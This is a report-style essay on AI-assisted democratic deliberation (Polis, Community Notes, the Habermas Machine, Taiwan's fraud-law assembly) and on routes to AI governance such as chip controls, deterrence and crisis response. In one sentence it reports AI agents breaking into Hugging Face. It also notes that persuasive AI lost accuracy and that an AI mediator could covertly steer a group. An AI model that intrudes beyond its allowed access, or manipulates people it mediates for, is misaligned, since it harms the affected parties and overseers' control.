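On all three of these, both parties moved in the same direction rather than toward each other, and the party that had been further away moved more. On a few proposals, including the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in renewable energy, they ended up slightly further apart.

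People who began at either end of the scale, at 0 or 10, moved closer to their opponents on all 26 proposals. Some of this movement would happen in any repeated survey, since they could only move inwards, but they moved significantly more than comparable people in the control group.

The participants also felt warmer towards each other's parties. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings hardly changed. These effects are large compared with the one-point effect Levy found from subscribing to a news outlet on Facebook, although a rating of 35 is still cold.

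Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the same people ten months later and found that their policy opinions had moved most of the way back. The remaining change seemed to disappear once the researchers compared it with changes in the control group.

The participants' voting intentions still differed from the control group's after a year. In October 2020, the control group preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 3.8 percentage points, and the participants did by 28.2. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more engaged in politics, since participants followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing. Greater engagement may be good for democracy, but a shift towards one candidate is not evidence that the two parties stayed closer together.

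The researchers argue that public consultation is still useful if opinions later drift back, because a government wants to know what people think while the arguments are fresh. This is reasonable if the government needs advice on a single decision, but a law on AI needs support for years, including from voters who never attended the weekend.

Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, an essay from inside the project, reports similar results from later events on climate change and democratic reform. It also says all 26 proposals in Dallas showed significant depolarisation, but this is true only of participants who started at the extremes. Fishkin's *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* draws on a larger experiment with a follow-up a year later. These studies come from overlapping teams, so a replication by researchers with no stake in the method would be more convincing.

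Some evidence comes from divides deeper than the American one. After a deliberative poll in Northern Ireland, Protestants and Catholics each saw the other community as more trustworthy and more open to reason than before.

### Counting support across camps

Most people will never attend an assembly, but many could vote on short statements online. Suppose a town with two camps votes on two statements about AI in its schools. Ninety per cent of camp A and 10 per cent of camp B support statement X, while 60 per cent of each camp support statement Y.

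| | Camp A | Camp B | Whole town, equal camps | Whole town, A is 80% | Lower of the two camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Statement X** | 90% | 10% | 50% | 74% | 10% |
| **Statement Y** | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If the camps are equal in size, Y also wins an ordinary count, by 60 per cent to 50. If camp A makes up 80 per cent of the town, X wins an ordinary count by 74 per cent to 60. A bridging method that ranks statements by their support in the less favourable camp still puts Y first, even though the larger camp prefers X.

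Different bridging methods can rank the same statements differently. Suppose 95 per cent of camp A and 40 per cent of camp B support a third statement, Z. Z loses to Y, 40 to 60, if each statement is scored by the lower of its two support figures, but narrowly wins, 0.38 to 0.36, if the two figures are multiplied together. Choosing the formula is a political decision as well as a technical one, because it determines how much strong support in one camp can make up for weak support in the other.

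No bridging method tests whether a statement is true, so a falsehood that both camps believe will score well, and a well-established fact that one camp rejects will score badly. Vague statements also have an advantage, since almost everyone can agree that AI should be used responsibly.

### Polis and Community Notes

Polis is a free online tool for large consultations. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's, but they can't reply to each other. The software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that win support in every group. As *Habermolt* (2026) notes, this maps the disagreement without trying to reduce it to a single statement.

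Taiwanese volunteers and officials used Polis in 2015 to discuss how to regulate Uber, and the government later adopted rules on some of the points that had wide support. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used it to discuss the future of their area. That is a large turnout for a local consultation, but people chose whether to take part, so the results may not represent other residents. The Taiwanese process also lost momentum after a few years, partly because the government was free to ignore its results.

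*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later paper by some of the researchers behind the Habermas Machine (described below), points out that tools like Polis can make little use of the reasoning behind a vote. Two people may reject the same statement because one thinks it too strict and the other too lenient. Language models could help by summarising thousands of comments, but *Agora* (2026) cites concerns about bias, misrepresentation and too much power over how people's words are interpreted.

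Community Notes, on the social network X, uses bridging to decide which corrections to show under misleading posts. Volunteers write notes and rate other people's as helpful or unhelpful. The software estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, without asking which party the person supports. In simplified form, it predicts a rating as

*i* + *f* × *v*

where *v* is the rater's viewpoint, *f* is the note's slant towards one side, and *i* is the support that doesn't depend on viewpoint. If *v* is 1 for camp A and −1 for camp B, statement X has an *i* of 0.5 and an *f* of 0.4, which gives 0.9 in one camp and 0.1 in the other. Statement Y has an *i* of 0.6 and no slant. The software decides whether to show a note mainly by *i*, so a large camp can't push its favourite through by numbers alone.

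The notes that appear are generally accurate. In a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA, Allen and colleagues checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found that 97.5 per cent were entirely accurate. But most notes never appear, because too few people from different sides rate them as helpful. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group often critical of X, examined 283 misleading posts about the American election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. On 74 per cent of those posts, X had not shown the notes to all users.

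Notes also tend to arrive late. Slaughter and colleagues found in 2025 that people reposted a misleading post about half as often once it had a note, but the reduction over the post's whole life was much smaller because much of the sharing had happened before the note appeared. These failures come partly from the method itself, because the camps agree most slowly, or not at all, on the posts that divide people most.

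### The Habermas Machine

Bridging methods like these choose among statements people have already written, whereas the Habermas Machine, built mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, drafts new ones. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

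The process took about 15 minutes for each question:

1. About five people each wrote a short opinion in private, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and the system combined the predictions as if it were counting votes in an election.
3. The participants rated and ranked the drafts that came out on top.
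4. They wrote criticisms of the winner, again in private, and the system used these to draft new versions.
5. They ranked the new versions and chose between the best old statement and the best new one.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom across several tests. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a participant who acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for winning. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest result, and the human mediators were not professionals. Participants saw one statement from each mediator, and neither statement had been revised after criticism. In other tests, participants preferred the revised statements to the originals about two-thirds of the time, so criticism may matter more than whether a person or a machine writes the statement.

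The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured this by subtracting the percentage of a group on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger side, so a group split three to two scores 20 points and one split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points, roughly equivalent to one person joining the larger side in every fifth discussion. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not become less divided.

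The machine probably wasn't essential to this effect, because opinions converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won. The researchers suggest the benefit may come from this kind of mediation, in which everyone speaks privately to a mediator who then proposes a compromise. The machine's main advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds, while a person needs several minutes.

It did not simply side with the majority. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of the groups on average, and the first drafts gave their opinions about that much weight. After the criticisms, that weight rose to 36 per cent.

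The researchers also recruited 200 people who reflected the UK population and had them discuss nine issues over three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Most participants in the other experiments were volunteers from an online research site, so the evidence from a representative group is limited to these 200 people. They also did not hear from experts, as members of an ordinary citizens' assembly would.

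### Criticism of the machine

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments, and much of the later work is about whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several criticisms. Volpe argues that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus, and that a machine built to produce consensus may work against people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández points out that the designers' choices of training data, target and method of combining preferences were political. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also warn that such tools can turn political conflicts into technical problems.

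Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement as well as resolve it, and that people may endorse a statement because they consider the process fair. This answers some of the criticism, but the system selects statements by their predicted support, so a group that needs to face a hard choice may get an agreeable paragraph that avoids it.

Others worry about what people lose by talking to a machine. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. In Dallas, opponents spent four days together and their feelings about each other's parties improved, whereas participants in the British experiments wrote alone and never met.

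People may also not want an AI mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) contrasts the British results with a survey in which 1,850 Germans assessed how useful AI would be for six tasks in a deliberation. The Germans were less favourable, but they were judging the idea without seeing any work by an AI system. A fair test would offer people a choice between a human and an AI mediator for a discussion they cared about.

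### Taiwan's assembly and its fraud law

In early 2024, scammers were using AI to make advertisements in which well-known people appeared to recommend investments. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, has described that year's assembly as a response to these advertisements. Its official topic was broader than scams. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* says participants discussed how large platforms should use AI to analyse information and keep it accurate, and whether companies or the government should take the lead.

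The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. On 23 March 2024, 447 people met online in 44 groups, 12 of them made up of people who worked in digital jobs. A platform built at Stanford University divided up the speaking time and prompted quieter members to speak. Tang says that AI only facilitated the discussion, and that participants had to convince the others at their table of ten before an idea could go further.

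| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Fine platforms heavily if they harm information integrity by misusing AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Suspend AI systems that break the standards until someone has reviewed them | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Make platforms detect and label AI-generated posts | 92.8% | 88.4% |
| Make platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

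The first three proposals had overwhelming support before the discussions and slightly less afterward. The assembly therefore confirmed an existing consensus and did not have to build one between opposed groups. On the fourth proposal, the discussion revealed a disagreement that the first survey had not shown, which may have been more useful to legislators than another near-unanimous result.

High levels of agreement can also hide the fact that participants have not chosen between competing answers. After the assembly, 85.3 per cent of participants said platforms should bear the main responsibility for information integrity, and 86.2 per cent said the government should, so at least 71 per cent must have agreed with both.

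On 17 April, the ministry discussed the results with international technology companies, which were positive about submitting their models for official evaluation. Taiwan's cabinet approved a draft anti-fraud law in May, and the legislature passed it on 12 July. The law bans fraudulent content in online advertisements and requires disclosure when advertisers use deepfakes of real people.

Tang gives a simpler account, in which more than 85 per cent of the assembly were happy with a package of policies, the rest could live with it, and the package became law two months later. The ministry's published results don't include a vote on a package, and two months fits the date of the draft law better than the date the law passed. The ministry says only that the public's opinions matched the draft. The assembly may have made the law easier to pass by showing that people didn't see it as censorship,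 but the government already had strong reasons to act against fraud.

Tang also says that, according to official sources, deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 per cent in 2025. If the figure is right, the law probably caused much of the drop, though a count of reported advertisements could also fall if scammers moved to private messages. Voluntary promises had not been enough. Meta told the ministry on 4 July 2024 that it would work to prevent fraud on its advertising platform, but Taipei Times (2024) reported ten days later that many fraudulent advertisements were still appearing there. In May 2025, the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million under the new law for failing to disclose who was behind some advertisements.

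### Public input on how AI behaves

AI companies have used similar methods to ask the public what their models should do. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The project was called Collective Constitutional AI. Researchers turned the statements that had support across opinion groups into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. They then trained one model on the public's list and another on Anthropic's own.

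Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that the publicly guided model showed less social bias on a standard test and was about as good at language and mathematics. About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. The project had little direct effect on Anthropic's products. The company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. Because the researchers had left out statements that divided the participants, the project couldn't help the company decide how a model should treat the most disputed subjects.

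In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge answers from its models. It compared their preferences with its published rules for model behaviour, then changed some of the rules and put off or rejected other changes. Participants did not discuss the questions with each other, so the exercise was closer to a detailed survey than an assembly.

In its Global Dialogues, which continued through 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project regularly asks about 1,000 people in dozens of countries what they want from AI. Participants also respond to each other's answers. The results give companies and governments information about countries they often overlook, but nobody has to act on the results. Stanford's deliberation researchers have worked with Meta on international forums, and in 2025 they began a forum on AI agents with several technology companies. That forum also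 had no authority over its sponsors.

Some researchers now want AI to deliberate in people's place. *Habermolt* notes that a machine can summarise thousands of opinions but people must still read, write and come back, so it proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. This would save time, but the people represented would not meet anyone from the opposing party. *Agora* instead has people practise finding consensus with AI characters based on real people's views.

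### Who takes part, and who sets the questions

A few hundred people can represent a country quite well if they are a true random sample. With 447 participants, the usual margin of error is about 5 percentage points. But fewer than 1 per cent of the people who received Taiwan's text message sent a valid reply, which is a greater problem than the sample size. Those who reply may be more interested in politics or more comfortable online, and inviting ten times as many people would not correct this bias.

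Only 11.7 per cent of the assembly's participants had no higher education, according to the ministry's figures, far below the share in the population, although Tang says the assembly mirrored the population in education, among other things. The ministry had matched participants to the population by sex, age and region. People with less schooling may be more exposed to some scams, so their underrepresentation mattered.

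Small discussion tables can also leave out one side entirely. If a camp makes up 10 per cent of the population, a randomly chosen table of five people has a 59 per cent chance of including none of its members, and a table of ten has a 35 per cent chance. Organisers can invite extra people from small groups and spread them across the tables, then give each of those people's opinions less weight in the count. But they have to decide in advance which divides matter.

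Organisers also influence the result by choosing the questions. In Taiwan, three of the four subtopics were about how platforms should use AI, and none covered whether they should use it at all. A company could hold a fair discussion about how its chatbot should talk to teenagers without asking whether to offer it to them at all. In Dallas, an advisory committee whose members held differing views checked the briefing materials, and participants could choose questions for the experts, although they couldn't add proposals to the questionnaire. Polis gives participants more control because anyone can add a statement, but the organisers still choose the topic and may remove statements.

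Opposed organisations could jointly approve the agenda for a public deliberation on a dispute over AI. A technology company and a trade union would probably disagree about which experts to invite, but each could choose half.

### A mediator that can persuade

An AI mediator could steer a group without anyone noticing. In an experiment with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that short conversations with AI systems could change people's political opinions, and that the methods that made the systems more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

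Tessler and colleagues measured how far the Habermas Machine's statements leaned to one side of a group's opinions, and found no clear link between that slant and how opinions changed. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because their measure of slant came from software that only roughly matched people's own descriptions of their positions, and a statement can also persuade by what it leaves out. Separate groups also moved in the same direction on several issues. Similar arguments from the participants could explain that, but so could a bias that the test missed.

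*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that the system may also predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or another language. If a prediction is wrong, the simulated election will still count that person's vote fairly, but the vote won't reflect what they want.

Most of these risks are easier to control if the mediator's owner has no stake in the result. A company's model shouldn't mediate a discussion about how to regulate that company. Organisers could have two models from different developers draft statements separately. They could also publish the instructions given to each model and let participants submit a draft of their own. The participants' final ranking is also a safeguard, although they can't reject a bias they haven't noticed.

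### From recommendation to rule

A citizens' assembly has only the power it is given. There is a good argument against letting it make law directly, because voters can't remove its members as they can legislators. Governments have instead put assemblies' recommendations to referendums. Irish voters approved the legalisation of abortion by 66 per cent to 34 in 2018, after a citizens' assembly had recommended it. In British Columbia, a new voting system proposed by an assembly won 57.7 per cent of the vote in 2005 and majorities in 77 of the province's 79 districts, but the old system stayed because the government had required 60 per cent overall.

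A referendum also tests whether people who did not take part in the deliberation will accept the agreement. Most voters have not read the briefing papers or met their opponents, and the Dallas results suggest that even participants may drift back to their earlier views. A proposal on AI is therefore more likely to last if many people already partly agree with it, as Taiwanese voters did on fraudulent advertisements. Where the public is bitterly divided, an assembly can identify a possible compromise, but politicians would still have to defend it.

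Without holding a referendum, a government or company could promise in advance to answer each recommendation by a set date and give reasons for any it rejected. This would take little effort and would let participants see whether anyone had listened. Two rival governments have no common electorate for a referendum, but they could make the same promise to an assembly drawn from both countries. An assembly that included China might be the most useful, but it would also be the hardest to run, because Chinese members might not feel free to criticise their own government's AI policy.

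## Must cooperation across divides come first?

Assemblies, funds and inspection systems take years to build, so it matters a good deal whether governments can manage AI before they have them. If even one route worked without cooperation across divides, such cooperation would not be a prerequisite. If five routes failed, it still might not be one, since a sixth route or a mixture of several might succeed. Whether a route works also depends on which aim of governance it is judged against. For example, a rule that keeps a dangerous model off the internet does nothing for a translator who has lost her job.

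Five alternatives have serious support: rules made by the few countries that host the leading developers, control of advanced chips, the influence of a large market, deterrence between rivals, and action forced by a crisis.

### Rules made by the host countries

A company has to obey the government of the place where it operates, and the leading AI companies operate in very few places. California's law on advanced models covers the main American developers, most of which have their headquarters there, and it didn't need China's approval. China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, although Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes their main purpose as controlling information. If only the leaders create danger, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, American and Chinese rules might be enough without an agreement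 between the two countries.

The weak point is open-weight models, which developers release for anyone to download, run privately and alter, whereas people can use a closed model only through its developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks. *Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also covers general ability.

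| Measured by | Ability | Models or period | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

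These figures show no clear trend, but all are under a year. A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability, because closed models sometimes improve suddenly. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in April 2026 and doesn't predict whether open models will match them as quickly. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder, a joint British and American test found that Kimi K3, another open model, did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

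Host-country rules on closed models therefore delay criminals' access to dangerous capabilities for roughly as long as open models lag behind closed ones. Suppose a hospital needs a year to replace its vulnerable software. If its government keeps a dangerous closed model away from criminals, but an open one catches up after six months, the hospital remains vulnerable for the remaining six months. Attacks are cheap to attempt. In AISI's tests, a long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

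The lag also limits how long the leaders can pause. A six-month pause would erase a four-month lead if open developers kept up their pace. Open developers might slow down too, if they rely partly on training their models on closed models' answers.

The best open models come from Chinese companies that American rules don't reach. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the scheme does not yet cover open ones. Restricting open models would also have drawbacks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself.

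The United States and China could close most of this gap if each controlled releases by its own companies. They would need similar rules, and each would have to check that the other was applying them, because one careless release would undo the restraint of both. That would be cooperation across the most important political divide in AI, but between two governments instead of 193. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that either government wants an enforceable agreement. The United States prefers to shield its companies and can regulate them at home if it changes its mind. China can't accept inspectors who would see its companies' models and training methods.

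### Control over chips

A government that controls the supply of advanced chips doesn't need the consent of the countries it cuts off. A handful of companies make the chips and the machines that produce them, mostly in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years.

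However, American controls have not kept Chinese developers far behind. The United States put Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, on a trade blacklist in January 2025. In June 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which in CAISI's tests matched the overall ability of an American model only six months older. The controls may still have slowed the company, since nobody knows what it would have built with unlimited chips.

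Chip controls also do little about a model that is already public. They can delay a large training run, but running the finished model takes far less hardware, as the $46 attack shows.

A more basic problem is that export controls restrict who gets the chips, not what the owner does with them. An American company could lose control of a system it trained entirely on legally bought chips. To prevent that, the United States would have to limit its own developers, and it may see less reason to do so if it thinks the controls have secured its lead. Chip controls can make an agreement between host countries easier to reach by keeping their number small, but those countries would still need the agreement.

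### Rules that spread through a large market

Europe has few leading AI companies but many customers, and companies often find it cheaper to sell one version of a product everywhere than to keep a separate one for the strictest market. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) predicted that parts of the EU's proposed AI Act would spread abroad in this way. They also expected other governments to copy parts of it into their own laws.

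Suppose a company has built a hiring program that meets the EU's rules, and a second version without the safeguards would cost $4 million to develop and maintain. If selling the compliant version in other countries would lose the company $3 million in sales, it does better to sell that version everywhere. If the loss would be $6 million, it will make both. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected the rules to spread most where developers have to build compliance in from an early stage, where customers will accept a slightly higher price, and where the sellers are multinationals. They thought this was likely for medical devices and some systems for managing workers, but less likely for credit scoring because its markets are more regional.

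Four years later, there is little evidence of such an effect. Chatham House concluded in March 2026 that it "has yet to materialize in AI". Many governments that might have copied the EU had moved away from strict regulation, or had turned to regional bodies or deals with the United States and China. South Korea is a partial exception. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" systems, a category similar to the EU's "high-risk" systems.

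The EU has also weakened its own rules. France and Germany successfully lobbied for lighter requirements on the large models behind products such as chatbots. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that a new EU law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Siegmann and Anderljung had thought these duties particularly likely to influence large American companies, so nobody can test their main prediction yet. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow an EU code of practice for general-purpose models, which is voluntary but explains how to meet legally binding duties. For now, changes in how those companies test and document their models outside Europe would be better evidence of the EU's influence.

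Even a very successful market rule affects only what companies want to sell. A laboratory that uses a dangerous system for its own research has no European customers to lose, and neither does an army. Market rules are better suited to faulty products, and could protect people in countries that had no part in writing them. They also depend on a great deal of earlier cooperation. The European market is so large because 27 countries, some several times richer than others, already make rules together.

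### Deterrence between rivals

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a way to govern transformative AI that requires no goodwill. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each major power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed likely to give one state control of superintelligence. Sabotage could begin with covert interference or cyberattacks and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. The name comes from the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens to stop a rival before it gains that control rather than retaliate after an attack.

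Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat is credible because large data centres are hard to put underground and most AI companies have lax security. It is less certain that the threat would deter anyone. As Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have pointed out that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it. If the state had nothing else to lose, it might as well carry on and hope to escape sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that carried on would also have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and would convince its rivals that it was hostile.

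A rival also has to notice the project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary in a magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress because better algorithms may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than competing American models.

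Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival has a secret superintelligence project. Suppose also that intelligence agencies detect a real project 80 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. Only about 30 per cent of their alarms would then be correct. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit something harmless, and would still miss one real project in five.

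Better security could make deterrence more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to resist hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile attacks would remain.

Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that rivals discuss their red lines, agree on steps short of war and let each other verify what they are doing. They say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, but that "more stable forms include verification and enforcement". Deterrence can therefore start without cooperation, but they want rivals to cooperate to make it safer. They expect the threat of sabotage to encourage this cooperation, since a government that fears an attack has a reason to accept inspectors.

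Michael Mazarr and Karl Mueller, two of the RAND researchers who criticised MAIM, have helped develop alternatives that rely less on threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) emphasise making AI development itself more resilient, which a country could do largely on its own. This approach is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which works only if each side's projects stay vulnerable. None of these strategies would stop a criminal from using a downloaded model.

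### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may become politically possible only when the consequences of doing nothing are too severe, probably after a crisis. Chatham House compares three earlier crises to see when a crisis makes such progress possible.

| Crisis | Who was harmed | Institutions available | Lasting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | All major economies at once | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | Stricter bank rules and a new international monitoring board |
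| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | More than 200,000 computers in 100 countries in a day | A national cyber centre in Britain, but no international body with authority | Reforms in Britain and very little internationally |
| COVID-19 | More than 7 million recorded deaths | A World Health Organization without enforcement powers | Little durable international machinery |

Chatham House concludes that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if it harms all major powers about equally and its causes are clear. It also helps if suitable institutions already exist and someone has the recognized authority to act. The scale of a disaster doesn't guarantee agreement. COVID-19 was by far the deadliest of the three crises, but governments disputed where it came from, and many people distrusted the experts.

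The AI security incidents of 2026 met few of these conditions. The known damage fell on particular companies and agencies, and political leaders still disagreed about how dangerous AI was. The incidents were followed by calls for a slowdown, the voluntary White House accord, the incident channel between the United States and China, and proposals in Congress, none of which legally binds a developer. The American government's June order on Anthropic's models and November rule on chips were binding, but they restricted foreigners' access, not how American companies develop AI. California and New York had already passed their laws on incident reporting in 2025. There is no sign that Congress had passed an AI safety law in response to the incidents by early December.

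Supporters of the crisis route can fairly say that these incidents were too small to test it. A larger one might produce binding rules, but too late to deal with some harms. Governments could not recall an open-weight model after an attack the way they rescued banks in 2008. The rules might also be unfair. Poorer countries suffered in the 2008 crisis too, but had little say in the financial reforms that followed.

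Chatham House recommends preparing before a crisis, because crises speed up the use of existing institutions but rarely create new ones. For example, AI safety institutes in different countries could agree in advance on how to share evidence after an accident. This is still cooperation, but a small group of technical bodies could manage it even if their governments' wider disputes remained unresolved.

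### Institutions before trust

People who distrust each other can sometimes agree on a rule and come to trust each other by watching it work. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described many such cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990), a study of how farmers, herders and fishers manage shared resources.

In the early 1970s, about 100 fishers at Alanya, on the Turkish coast, were competing for the best fishing spots, sometimes violently. After a decade of trial and error, they had a list of spots and drew lots for them each September. Every day until January, each boat moved one spot to the east, and after that, one spot to the west, so everyone had a turn at the best places. The rule did not require the fishers to like each other first. Checking that people followed it took almost no effort, because fishers whose turn had come at a good spot wanted to use it and would notice an intruder.

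Ostrom found that lasting arrangements for sharing resources tended to have clear boundaries, monitors who answered to the users, penalties that started small, and rules that users could help change. The INF Treaty suggests that something similar is possible between enemies. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on inspections because they did not trust each other.

*Revisiting the Commons* (1999), which Ostrom wrote with four colleagues, lists reasons why what worked in villages may not work for the whole planet. A global agreement has far more participants, with greater cultural differences, and has to deal with faster change. It also usually needs the consent of every country it binds. And because there is only one planet, there are no others to learn from after a mistake, as there are for a village.

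AI adds to these difficulties. The fishers could see each other's boats, while a government can't see most of what happens inside a rival's laboratories. The fishers also had ten years to get the rule right and could survive a bad season while learning. Ostrom's approach therefore suits problems that a small group can observe and where it can recover from its mistakes, such as exchanging reports of minor incidents. If the US and China exchanged such reports honestly, this could give both governments some evidence about each other before a serious accident. Trial and error would be much riskier for a limit meant to prevent the first uncontrollable system.

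### The price of broad agreement

The Carnegie Endowment expects treaties to be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term because governments take so long to negotiate and ratify them. Suppose talks on a new danger took three years and open-weight models trailed closed ones by six months. If one company had a dangerous closed model when the talks began, anyone might be able to download an equivalent six months later, with two and a half years of talks remaining.

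A rule that every government must accept also tends to be weak. Imagine five governments that would accept compulsory safety tests of at most 12, 10, 8, 6 and 1 weeks. All five could agree only on a one-week test, but if the most reluctant one stayed out, the other four could agree on six weeks. Little is lost if the country that stays out has no advanced developers, but if it is the United States, the longer test might not apply to most of the leading models.

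Chatham House makes the same criticism of the UN's search for consensus. Before the New Delhi summit in February 2026, it predicted in *Do AI summits work?* (2026) that the summit would not produce a meaningful governance agreement, because it was "too crowded a platform". The voluntary declaration that followed confirmed this prediction.

Small groups have their own drawbacks. The Carnegie Endowment warns that separate institutions can leave gaps, repeat each other's work and let governments choose whichever one suits them. Countries that did not help write the rules may also have little interest in enforcing them. Carnegie nevertheless expects AI governance to consist of several overlapping institutions, each with the members its task requires.

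### Whose agreement each aim needs

A government can protect workers mostly on its own, provided it can get a law through its legislature. Employers might move some work abroad, but nurses and warehouse workers have to be where the patients and goods are. But no government can stop a catastrophic open release by a foreign developer without help from the developer's country, unless it is prepared to use force. If dangerous models become cheaper to build, help will be needed from more countries. Legitimacy involves the most people, because rules that affect everyone need some acceptance even in places where nobody builds advanced AI.

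| Aim | Whose agreement it needs | Divide it must cross | What one side can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing a catastrophic release | Every country that hosts a developer able to build such a model, at present mainly the United States and China | Rivalry between great powers | Restrict its own developers and strengthen its defences |
| Limiting a race | The leading developers and their governments | Rivalry between great powers and between companies | Slow down slightly, publish safety tests and offer inspections |
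| Protecting workers | Each country's legislature, ideally with employers and unions | Political parties and economic interests within the country | Most of what is needed |
| Sharing gains | The countries and companies that would pay, and the recipients if there are conditions | Rich and poor countries, and rich and poor people within them | Give aid or access without conditions |
| Legitimacy | Enough of the people affected in each country, including those without advanced developers | Income, beliefs and political allegiance | Consult its own public and answer the results |
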